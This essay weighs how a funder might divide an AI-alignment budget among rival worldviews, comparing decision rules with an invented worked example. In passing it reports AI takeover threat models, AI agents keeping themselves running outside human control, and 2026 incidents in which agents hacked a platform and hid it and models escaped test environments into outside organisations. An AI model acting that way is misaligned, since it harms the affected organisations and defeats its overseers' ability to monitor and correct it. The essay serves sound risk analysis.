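# Acting on divided credence among rival alignment worldviews: expected value, budget shares, bargaining and the single best model

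## The decision, the worldviews and the four rules

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on it. The money could go to interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained model, to a campaign for an international halt on AI development, or to helping hospitals and power companies withstand AI-assisted attacks. Which of these looks sensible depends on what the funder expects AI to do over the next decade or so, and well-informed people disagree sharply about that. The funder has read their arguments and finds three of the positions plausible.

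Philosophers have long studied the closely related problem of how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. Most of the exact rules for acting on divided belief come from that work. The funder is mainly uncertain about facts, such as how fast AI will improve and whether current safety methods will keep working, so some of the rules may not apply.

A worldview is a connected set of beliefs about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and what matters, which together imply what to do. An agenda is a line of work to fund or pursue, such as interpretability research or campaigning for a halt. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, here that a whole worldview is right. The stakes of a worldview are the good that the whole budget would do if that worldview is right and the funder spends it all on the agenda the worldview favours. Stakes therefore measure how much the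 money can change, rather than the amount of danger expected under that worldview.

### The hard-alignment view

The best-known holders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky cofounded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Soares (2026) summarizes the view in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*: if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies.

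MIRI's *The Problem* gives the longer argument. MIRI expects AI progress to continue past human level, and superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, to follow soon after. An AI that can carry out long projects has to keep working towards a result whatever obstacles arise. The chess program Stockfish does this without any malice towards its opponent. A far more capable system acting in the world would likewise treat people who try to switch it off or change its goals as obstacles.

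That would be tolerable if developers could choose the goals. MIRI thinks they can't, because training adjusts a network until its visible behaviour scores well, which doesn't determine what goals the network pursues. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans came to like sweet and fatty food, which was a good proxy for nutrition until junk food existed. MIRI expects training to produce similar proxies.

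MIRI argues for a halt, and not just more research, because a system's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance of taking over. It may behave well only because it has no such chance, and developers who get the real case wrong do not get another attempt. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, since too few people can tell a workable proposal from a lethal one. It thinks the delay needed could last generations of researchers. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

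MIRI therefore wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and setting up a chain of command for shutting it down. It also wants a worldwide ban. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that its governance team has drafted a sample treaty and compared four governance scenarios, finding that every one except a halt carried an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Soares would let specialised work such as cancer research continue, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, when asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips.

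The events of 2026 have not softened the view. In the October interview that Gioino describes, Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide it. Soares said the incident gave him some hope, because the public saw part of his argument confirmed without any known lasting harm. A memo listed among MIRI's autumn updates argues that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, so people could not count on being able to shut them down.

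The year's mathematics is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's view than it looks. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as the newsletter writer Zvi reported in November in *AI #196*. The world's survival after such a proof doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view, because he had allowed for this case. In a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the catastrophe, and much less so with one designing nanomachinery. The proof doesn't confirm his view either, since Ngo also expected superhuman theorem-proving from systems narrower than people had assumed such feats would require.

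### The iterative view

Many researchers at the leading AI companies think alignment can improve step by step, the way engineers improve bridges and aircraft. Developers release a system, find out how it fails, and fix the next one. This works only if every failure is survivable. Defenders think this will be the case because each new model is expensive to build and improves only modestly on the last, so one model is unlikely to suddenly become able to overpower everyone.

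Ngo gave a more general reason in 2021. Problems become much easier to understand, publicise and solve as they get closer and more concrete, and he took this to be a key reason why so many past predictions of doom failed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, discusses more recent evidence in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on his blog Windows on Theory. He observes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how closely they follow the written specification of their intended behaviour. He adds that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes of greater capability.

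The matching agenda is empirical research on existing models, covering interpretability, tests of behaviour, monitoring and better training methods. MIRI objects that lessons from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. The weight this objection deserves depends partly on how fast AI advances. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The Problem* asked whether its conclusion would survive a three-year window in which researchers could work on near-human systems before any became obviously superintelligent. The commenter thought such a window would make the likelihood of an AI takeover far more complicated to analyse. That seems right, because researchers would have near-human systems to iterate on, though it remains open whether what they learned would transfer to stronger ones.

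People who work this way have become more worried during 2026 but have not given up the method. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

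The year's security incidents bear more directly on the iterative view than on the others. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes OpenAI models that were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then searched for similar cases and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, in cases going back to April. A defender can fairly say that iteration is working, since the damage seems to have been limited and one company's failure led another to look for its own. The delays are harder to defend, because developers must notice failures to learn from them, and OpenAI took days to notice while Anthropic probably took months.

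One response has been to ask for more time. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reports a statement in which roughly 1,337 employees, including senior staff from all the major Western laboratories, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing the frontier. Zvi's *AI #197* summarises the essay and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Anthropic's purpose differs from MIRI's, although their proposals can sound alike. Anthropic wants a pause so that alignment research and social institutions can catch up before development continues, whereas MIRI wants a halt because it doubts that present methods can catch up.

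### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject an assumption that the other two camps mostly share, that superintelligence is the thing to plan for. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They offer "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

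The prediction rests on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion, which Narayanan draws in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same project. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then adopt the product and adapt their work to it, which is slow because firms must reorganise, train staff, and satisfy regulators and insurers. A high score on a model evaluation reflects progress at the first stage and doesn't show that the eventual product is useful. If the later stages set the pace, society has years to see problems coming.

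Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means building society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They would put most defences downstream of the model, such as in email filters, software security and public health, because they don't think anyone can make a model safe in isolation from its use. They are also wary of restricting AI to a handful of approved developers, which they think creates single points of failure, and a halt would restrict AI even further.

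In May, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still treated this view as the fundamental question. In June, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, carried the description "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". They are expanding the essay into a book, which the newsletter lists for publication in 2027.

Business adoption since then looks much as they would expect. In *AI #193*, Zvi quotes the policy writer Samuel Hammond, who says that only about half of the Fortune 500 have adopted AI and that they spend very little on it. Zvi also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who still runs into Fortune 100 firms with no coding agents. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from people with no obvious wish to support the normal-technology case.

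Evidence from the AI laboratories is harder to reconcile with the view. Zvi's *AI #194* recounts that the research group METR published a report in November on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that many forecasters shortened their timelines in response. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now speaks of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". An AI company that uses its own models to build better ones doesn't have to wait for a logistics firm to reorganise its warehouses. AI could therefore spread through the wider economy as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor say while capabilities advance quickly inside a few companies. Slow diffusion would then no longer guarantee time to prepare. The adoption figures cannot settle whether this is happening.

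### A worked example

None of the three views can be ruled out, then, and a person can hold a mixture. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. In the 2026 interview that Wiblin introduces, Ord recommends a moratorium on superintelligence and a portfolio of work that would be worth doing whether such AI arrives next year or after 2040. His advice sounds reasonable, but it leaves open how much money should go to each part of the portfolio.

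The numbers below are invented to help compare rules for answering that question. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers don't describe any actual funder.

| Worldview | Agenda it favours | Credence | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | Campaign for a halt | 20% | 100 |
| Iterative | Empirical alignment research | 50% | 10 |
| Normal technology | Resilience | 30% | 1 |

The credences add up to 100%, so the funder is treating exactly one of the worldviews as right. How to arrive at such figures is a separate problem. The stakes are measured in units of good. One unit is the good that spending the whole $100 million on resilience would do if the normal-technology view is right. Listing the stakes in one column assumes that the three worldviews share a common scale, and that assumption needs its own defence.

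Two further assumptions complete the set-up. Each worldview finds value only in its own agenda, so if the hard-alignment view is right, money spent on interpretability or resilience does no good at all. And half the money does half the good. Suppose the funder spends *h* million dollars on the halt campaign, *e* million on empirical research and *r* million on resilience, with *h* + *e* + *r* = 100. The result is then:

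- *h* units of good if the hard-alignment view is right;
- *e*/10 units if the iterative view is right;
- *r*/100 units if the normal-technology view is right.

For example, a split of 40, 40 and 20 yields 40, 4 or 0.2 units, depending on which worldview is correct.

Both assumptions are false of the real agendas. MIRI points out that its off switch would also help with smaller AI mishaps, which is a resilience benefit, and Anthropic's interest in an option to pause shows that people doing iterative work also see some value in having one. Returns are not proportional to funding either. MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million for its first fundraiser in six years. An organisation of that size would struggle to absorb an extra $100 million, and the last few million would surely do less than the first few. The assumptions are still useful because they make the differences between the rules easy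 to see, and they are easy to relax later.

### The four rules

- Maximising expected value means averaging the worldviews' estimates of what each agenda would achieve, weighted by credence, and choosing the split of the money with the highest average.
- Budget shares means setting aside a fixed part of the money for each worldview, usually in proportion to credence, and spending each part as that worldview advises.
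- Bargaining means imagining a delegate for each worldview, with influence in proportion to credence, and spending the money as the delegates would settle by votes or by a deal.
- The favourite-theory rule means spending all the money as the single worldview with the highest credence advises.

A person choosing a career has the same problem with a budget of years instead of dollars, and years are harder to split. A campaign can use $20 million, a fifth of $100 million, but few research jobs can use someone for one day a week. Expertise takes years to build, and some choices close off others. For example, a laboratory may hesitate to hire somebody who has campaigned to shut it down. A person could act on the worldviews one after another over a working life, but the order would matter a great deal, because if Soares is right about the next decade, they may never get to the second one.

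People with similar worries have made different choices about where to work. Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014. Hubinger, with his odds of over 10%, leads a research team at Anthropic, while Coxon resigned from the same company. Before resigning, Coxon asked Soares for his opinion, and Soares suggested that he consider organising his coworkers instead. Gioino reports that Soares is now "super glad" Coxon ignored him.

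## What it means for one worldview to have higher stakes

In the worked example, the hard-alignment view has stakes of 100 and the normal-technology view has stakes of 1. A funder who mistakes these numbers for measures of how bad things will get can misallocate the money.

### Three meanings of the word

A worldview's "stakes" can mean the size of the catastrophe it predicts. They can also mean the difference a dollar makes if the worldview is right, which the table lists for the whole budget. Or they can mean how important this decision is, if the worldview is right, compared with the other decisions the funder will face.

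Only the difference a dollar makes enters an expected-value sum. Write *c* for the funder's credence in a worldview, and *V*(*a*) for how good the outcome is if that worldview is right and the funder chooses option *a*. The expected value of *a* is the sum of *c* × *V*(*a*) over all the worldviews. To choose between *a* and *b*, the funder subtracts one sum from the other, which leaves the sum of

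*c* × [*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)].

If the hard-alignment view implies a loss of a million units that no grant can prevent, that loss appears in both *V*(*a*) and *V*(*b*) and cancels when the two are compared. A catastrophe matters to this comparison only to the extent that the funder's choice changes how likely or how severe it is.

People working on AI risk sometimes confuse the chance of doom with the chance that their work will prevent it. A "Pascal's mugging" is a demand to give up something real for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, and defenders of AI safety work sometimes reply that the work can't be one because doom is likely. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, rejects this reply. In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange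 for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you have no reason to hand over the wallet because the stranger almost certainly can't fix the coin. Thornley thinks that people who work on AI safety do have a high enough chance of making a difference, but that they have to argue for that chance directly. They also have to subtract the chance of making things worse, which matters because people in the field disagree about which projects raise the risk.

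In a 2018 post on dividing its money among worldviews, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used "total value at stake" for both the value that exists in the world if a worldview is right and the good a funder could do if it is right. The post used the first meaning when it said there is "more total value at stake in the world as a whole" on a view that animals matter. Only the second meaning belongs in an expected-value calculation, because the lives of wild fish, for example, could hold a vast amount of value even if a donor could do nothing for them. The post used this second meaning in its example of a funder with 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, where B's giving opportunities are 1,000 times as good if B is right as A's are if A is right. B's opportunities then count for 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, and A's for 0.8.

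Stakes can also mean how important a decision is relative to other decisions, which is the sense bargaining rules use. Multiplying every value a worldview assigns by ten makes the worldview count for ten times as much in the expected-value sum, but it doesn't change how the worldview ranks decisions by importance. The $100 million could be the most important money the funder will ever spend according to the normal-technology view, even though that view's stakes are only 1. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think it appropriate, at least at first sight, to give priority in each choice to the theories that treat it as unusually important.

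### Why near-certain doom can mean low stakes

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a worldview is right. The odds of catastrophe are *r*/(1−*r*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes log-odds as stretching out probabilities near zero and one. Halving the odds reduces a risk of 0.5 to 0.33, but reduces a risk of 0.9999 only to 0.9998.

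Now suppose that a given amount of work lowers the log-odds by a fixed small amount, *d*, whatever the starting risk. The slope of the log-odds with respect to *r* is 1/*r* + 1/(1−*r*), which equals 1/[*r*(1−*r*)]. Turning this round, the work lowers the risk itself by about

*d* × *r*(1−*r*).

If avoiding the catastrophe is worth *W*, the stakes are roughly *W* × *d* × *r*(1−*r*). The figures below assume *d* = 0.01.

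| Risk *r* | *r*(1−*r*) | Fall in risk | Compared with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 250 times less |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 in 10,000 | 2.8 times less |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 in 10,000 | the same |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 in 10,000 | 2.8 times less |
| 0.9999 | about 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,500 times less |

Alignment work does the most good when the outcome is uncertain. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.001, things will almost certainly go well without the work. If the risk is 0.9999, so much else has to go right that one more improvement will hardly ever prevent the catastrophe. On this assumption, someone who is almost certain of doom gives a funder very little reason to act on that prediction, despite predicting the largest catastrophe.

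Few pessimists are that certain. MIRI's leaders put the risk above 90%, and at 90% the stakes are still more than a third of what they are at even odds. They are the same at 10%, which is Hubinger's minimum, so whether doom is 10% or 90% likely makes no difference to the stakes. The effect becomes large only closer to certainty, and at 99% the stakes are 25 times lower than at even odds.

Suppose that in the worked example the risk *r* is 95% if the hard-alignment view is right and 10% if the iterative view is, and that avoiding extinction is worth the same in both cases. Then *r*(1−*r*) is 0.0475 for the hard-alignment view and 0.09 for the iterative view. If the budget produced the same shift in log-odds either way, the hard-alignment view would have about half the stakes of the iterative view. The table instead gives it ten times the stakes. For that ratio to hold, the halt campaign would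 have to shift the log-odds about 19 times as far as the research does.

That isn't absurd, because a halt would be a large improvement. Say the campaign has a 1% chance of winning a treaty, and the treaty would cut the risk from 95% to 20%. The campaign then lowers expected risk by 0.75 percentage points. Research that shifts the log-odds by 0.01 lowers a 10% risk by 0.09 points, so the campaign lowers risk about eight times as much, which is close to the table's ten. These numbers are as invented as the table's, but they show that high stakes for the hard-alignment view would have to come from a campaign with a real chance of success, not just a more frightening forecast.

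The treaty also shows the main limit of the log-odds assumption, which describes work that adds a little to many other efforts. One argument for the assumption is that alignment succeeds if the quality of the world's research passes some threshold, and that our uncertainty about this quality follows a logistic distribution, a kind of bell curve. Each unit of extra quality then shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever the threshold lies, and its effect at a risk of 0.9999 is about 2,500 times lower than at even odds. The effect is about 1,000 times lower with a normal distribution, and about ten million times lower with a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme values much more common. It looks fairly robust that extra work has less effect at very high risk than at even odds, but how much less depends on the distribution.

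We also have no particular reason to expect a dollar to buy the same shift under every worldview, since the agendas and obstacles differ. The formula treats catastrophe as all or nothing, so it captures little of the value of resilience, which mostly reduces harms that come in degrees.

A funder who uses the formula also has to apply it to each worldview separately and average the results. Suppose a funder splits credence evenly between a worldview with a risk of 0.9999 and one with a risk of 0.001. The world is almost certainly doomed on the first and almost certainly fine on the second, so the work changes little on either, and the average of the two values of *r*(1−*r*) is only about 0.00055. Applying the formula to the average risk of about 0.5 would instead give 0.25, some 450 times more, and wrongly suggest that this is where work does the most good. When building a blended model, it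 is safer to average what the agendas would achieve than to average the risks.

### Whether the worldviews share a scale

The discussion so far has assumed that avoiding the catastrophe is worth the same, *W*, whichever worldview is right. Open Philanthropy recognised in 2018 that such an assumption might fail, and distinguished two ways of modelling worldviews. A funder can treat them as different empirical beliefs, assign them probabilities and calculate expected values, or treat them as agents with fundamentally different goals who can make trades and agreements with one another. Only the first approach requires a common unit of good, because two agents can make a deal without agreeing on what their satisfactions are worth.

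In Open Philanthropy's main example, changing the unit of value can reverse the recommendation even if the donor's credences stay the same. On an "animal-inclusive" view, a chicken's life counts for at least 1% as much as a human's. On a "human-centric" view it counts for nothing. Suppose a donor has 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view and holds the value of a human life fixed across both. A chicken's life is then worth at least 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of a human's in expectation. Charities can help so many chickens per dollar that the donor would probably give a great deal of money to help them. If the donor instead holds the value of a chicken's life fixed, a human life is worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. Even a 10% credence in the human-centric view then makes the average astronomical, so the chickens get almost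 nothing. Open Philanthropy's author found it more intuitive to fix the value of a human life but knew of no clear principle for doing so.

The problem usually doesn't come up when the uncertainty is about facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that a gambler can count every outcome in dollars and a football coach can count every outcome in points. Some philosophers think moral theories have no such common unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote Edward Gracely, who argued in 1996 that each moral system is a way of viewing reality and that their "differing visions" "cannot be directly compared". For instance, one theory may only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, while another only ranks outcomes as better or worse, and it is hard to see what unit the two could share.

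*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends comparing stakes across moral theories, but first presents the best arguments against it. One concerns utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the badly off. Prioritarianism might value benefits to the rich as much as utilitarianism does and benefits to the poor more, or it might value benefits to the poor equally and benefits to the rich less. Neither theory settles which. Another argument, from Brian Hedden, is that natural-looking units can lead to absurd results when one theory counts total happiness and the other counts average happiness.

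The most general objection to comparing stakes across theories is that each theory's units are arbitrary. A theory that consistently ranks gambles determines the ratios between differences in value. For example, if a sure thing is exactly as good as a coin flip between something better and something worse, the step up from the sure thing equals the step down. But doubling all of a theory's numbers leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged, so the claim that one theory has "bigger" numbers than another seems to mean nothing.

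MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument would rule out even comparisons that are obvious. Suppose two versions of utilitarianism agree completely about humans, but only one gives weight to animals. It is natural to say that a human life has the same value on both and that more is at stake on the version that includes animals. People also make such comparisons in everyday speech, for example when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. Hard cases therefore show that some comparisons fail, but in their view it would be premature to conclude that all do.

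Giving every theory the same range, from its worst option to its best, rules out in advance that one theory could have higher stakes than another, even though it seems fair. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of utilitarianism, only one of which counts animals. A world of 100 humans has a value of 100 on both versions, and a world that also contains 800 animals has a value of 500 on the version that counts them. If both scales must run from 0 to 100, the humans' value drops to 20 on that version, although the two versions agree about humans. In the worked example, equal ranges would turn stakes of 100, 10 and 1 into three equal numbers, and the choice would then depend on credence alone.

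A funder who refuses all comparisons of value between worldviews can't also give extra weight to the one with higher stakes. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) notes this tension. It describes someone with 51% credence in a theory on which one act is slightly better and 49% in a theory on which it is enormously worse. Many people feel that the second theory should decide the choice, but this makes sense only if "slightly" and "enormously" are on the same scale. Open Philanthropy was unsure how far the problem extends, and expected to settle on an allocation between those the two models recommend.

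### Where disagreements about alignment fall

Most of the disagreement in the worked example is about facts. Soares and Hubinger both want to prevent human extinction, but they disagree about how likely it is and what would prevent it. Open Philanthropy's own scheme supports this reading. The worldviews it wanted to keep separate differed over animals and the long-term future. It placed its work on advanced AI mainly in the long-term group, where it would judge every grant by how much it improved civilisation's long-term prospects. It would therefore compare a halt campaign and an interpretability project there on the same measure.

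*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed optimistic and pessimistic positions on AI from Lex Fridman's podcast, covering existential risk, jobs and human relationships. It found that the disagreements came mainly from different causal models, forecasts, and ideas of intelligence and control, rather than from moral differences. The analysis covers the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the reasons that convinced them. Someone who privately gives little weight to future people might still prefer to argue on air about timelines.

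The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the risk over the next century tried to find out why. According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither side moved much after seeing new information and opposing arguments. The main disagreements concerned the longer-term future and who should bear the burden of proof. The dispute about the burden of proof is harder to express as a probability than the one about the future, which is factual even if nobody can settle it yet.

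Three parts of the disagreement aren't purely factual. The value of future generations is the most familiar and probably the easiest to deal with. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to counting only the 8 billion people alive now and to counting everyone who might ever live, and that the second group is a million times as large. If the funder holds the value of a present life fixed across the two views, preventing extinction is worth about 4 million billion present lives on average. If the funder instead holds the value of preventing extinction fixed, preventing it is worth about 16 billion present lives, which is 250,000 times less. This is one of the cases where MacAskill and colleagues find the right comparison obvious. The two views agree about choices that affect only present people, so the value of a present life should be the same in both.

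In the worked example, counting future people multiplies the value of preventing extinction by the same factor under the hard-alignment and iterative views, so the ratio between their stakes stays at ten to one. If resilience mainly helps people alive today, though, the stakes of the normal-technology view would shrink relative to both. Even without counting future people, reducing a large enough catastrophic risk could be worthwhile for the present generation's sake, as Open Philanthropy observed.

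Attitudes to risk are harder to account for. The figure of 100 for the hard-alignment view may stand for something like a 1% chance of 10,000 units, and treating that as equal to 100 units for certain assumes a particular attitude to risk. Someone who judges options only by their worst possible outcome would give the campaign no credit, since it might fail and leave everyone dead anyway. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that people can be morally uncertain about how to handle uncertainty over facts. A funder who is unsure about this can't settle it by calculating an expected value, because doing so already assumes an answer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit a similar gap in their bargaining approach, which assumes that every theory treats factual uncertainty in the standard way.

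Standards of evidence cause the most trouble for this funder. Open Philanthropy discussed people who distrust unusual conclusions drawn from speculation about the distant future, partly because such speculation seems to have a poor record. Using an expected-value calculation to address their doubt means multiplying speculative numbers together, which is the procedure they distrust. Open Philanthropy called views divided in this way "practically incommensurable", meaning that nobody has a workable method of comparing them that is fair to both. A sceptic about AI doom could object to the table for the same reason. By entering 100 for the hard-alignment view, the funder has already treated a guess about treaties and superintelligence as comparable to better-evidenced estimates of what protects a hospital. Lowering the credence from 20% to 10% would halve the weight of that guess, but it wouldn't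 answer a sceptic who thinks the guess shouldn't be in the table.

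## Where the weights on worldviews come from

All four rules need a weight for each worldview. The worked example assumes 20%, 50% and 30%. Most people who hold numbers like these have not worked through every argument themselves. They have read some of the debate, formed an impression, and adjusted it because people they respect disagree.

Your own impression is the credence you would reach by weighing the arguments and evidence yourself. Your all-things-considered credence also accounts for what other people believe and how reliable they are. Suppose the funder's own impression is that the hard-alignment view has a 50% chance of being right, and three equally well-informed advisers each say 10%. Weighting all four opinions equally gives an all-things-considered credence of 20%, the figure in the worked example.

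That average assumes there are four separate opinions. If two of the advisers never examined the question and adopted a third adviser's 10%, there are only two opinions, 50% and 10%, and the average is 30%. Under budget shares, the halt campaign would then get $30 million instead of $20 million.

Deference can also be circular. Suppose one researcher's own impression supports 50% credence in a worldview and another's supports 10%. They talk, split the difference, and both report 30%. A third person who hears 30% from each may think two independent judgements agree, when the researchers' own impressions differed sharply. If the third person adopts the number and repeats it, it will seem better supported even though nobody has learned anything new. A funder can reduce this problem by asking advisers for their own impressions and then averaging them.

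### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

The funder doesn't have to weight everyone equally. One seemingly natural approach is to give the most weight to whoever has thought about a subject longest. On AI risk, that is probably Yudkowsky, whose 2022 essay suggested that humanity was almost certain to be wiped out and could at best "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that many people were adopting this estimate out of respect for its author. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

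Garfinkel's evidence is Yudkowsky's record of predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small group with little computing power to find a few key insights and set off an explosion in AI capabilities. Progress since then has instead depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute, such as his view that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had gaps too large to support the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalls assigning at the time.

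Garfinkel admits that he picked out bad predictions and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. This is a serious weakness, because the funder needs to know how Yudkowsky compares with other people, and a few selected misses can't show that he did worse than others who made bold claims over the same two decades. Hanson also made mistakes in the 2008 debate, such as praising Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Still, most of Yudkowsky's misses predicted sudden and dramatic change, as his current forecast does. Garfinkel later conceded that he had done little to weigh this record against Yudkowsky's long experience, but he stood by the charge of bias.

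Ngo disagreed strongly in the comments. He thought that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made any big claims. He also thought Garfinkel's method favours people who report all-things-considered credences over people who report their own impressions. The first group look better calibrated, but they may be repeating what others think, so rewarding them would encourage circular deference. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would still give his worldview substantial weight after correcting for that. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker isn't necessarily a good source of probabilities, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

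### How much the weights change a decision

Ngo argued that even if Yudkowsky's credences are twice as high as they should be, the error should rarely change a grant decision in a field as uncertain as alignment.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied with the example of biosecurity. Preventing a pandemic from causing extinction only helps if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 99.99% chance of AI doom therefore divides the value of that work by 10,000, while a 50% chance only halves it. Shah had the 99.99% figure second-hand, and another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real view was nearer 95%, which would divide the value by 20.

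Ngo objected that Shah had taken one number from Yudkowsky's worldview and ignored the rest. Someone who defers to Yudkowsky about the probability of doom should also defer to him about how little AI funding can achieve, and then moving the biosecurity money into AI looks less attractive. To show how to treat a worldview's claims together, Ngo used another of Shah's examples, a hypothetical organisation to help Yudkowsky get more done. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Yudkowsky might put the chance of that at 90%, and Ngo put it at 10%. Ngo halved the 90% to correct for overconfidence, gave the result 30% of the weight, and gave the other 70% to researchers who share his own view:

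0.3 × (0.5 × 0.9) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

On Ngo's view alone the figure is 0.1, so substantial deference to Yudkowsky makes the organisation look only about twice as good.

Shah called this a "crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". Suppose one person is 70% confident in the case for treating children for parasitic worms and another is 50% confident. Dividing 70 by 50 gives 1.4, but we can't tell from that ratio whether the treatment is better than giving poor families cash. Shah thought the analysis should compare two uses of the money and include the size of the payoff.

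Averaging over worldviews does make the 10,000-fold discount largely disappear. Suppose a funder gives weight *w* to a worldview on which doom is 99.99% likely, and the rest to one on which it is 50% likely. The chance that humanity survives AI, so that biosecurity work can pay off, is

*w* × 0.0001 + (1 − *w*) × 0.5.

This is about 0.4 if *w* is 20% and about 0.3 if *w* is 40%. Doubling the pessimist's weight lowers the value of the work by a quarter, and the full discount applies only to a funder who defers completely. However, a worldview on which an option is 1,000 times better than the alternatives can dominate the average even with a small weight, whereas one on which the option is worthless can only remove its own share of the average. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would rate the organisation in Ngo's example about 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Ngo thought this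 guess uncharitable, but if it were right, Ngo's factor of two would leave out most of the effect of deferring to Yudkowsky.

### Weighting worldviews by their advice

Later in the discussion, Ngo turned out to have a different procedure in mind. He wanted the decision-maker to find a compromise between policies, each worked out separately from one worldview. Shah restated this as choosing a panel of people, weighting them by how good they seem, and spending money on their recommendations in proportion to those weights. He accepted that most of his earlier calculations made little sense under this procedure. But he pointed out that moving a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would still redirect a fifth of the resources, whatever the weight measures. For the funder in the worked example, that is $20 million.

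Ngo expected a smaller effect, because a worldview that loses weight could give up influence over things that matter little to it and keep influence over those that are crucial to it. Shah replied that money and people are useful to every worldview, so one can gain only if another loses. Ngo answered that the alignment field didn't know how to use more funding at the time, but agreed that reallocating people would make a big difference.

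They also disagreed about what the weights should measure. Ngo thought they should measure the quality of a worldview's advice, which can differ from the quality of its predictions. He imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly foresees that computing power will drive AI progress, but only because he believes everything is predetermined and individuals are powerless. This Kurzweil predicts well but may have no idea which policies would make a difference.

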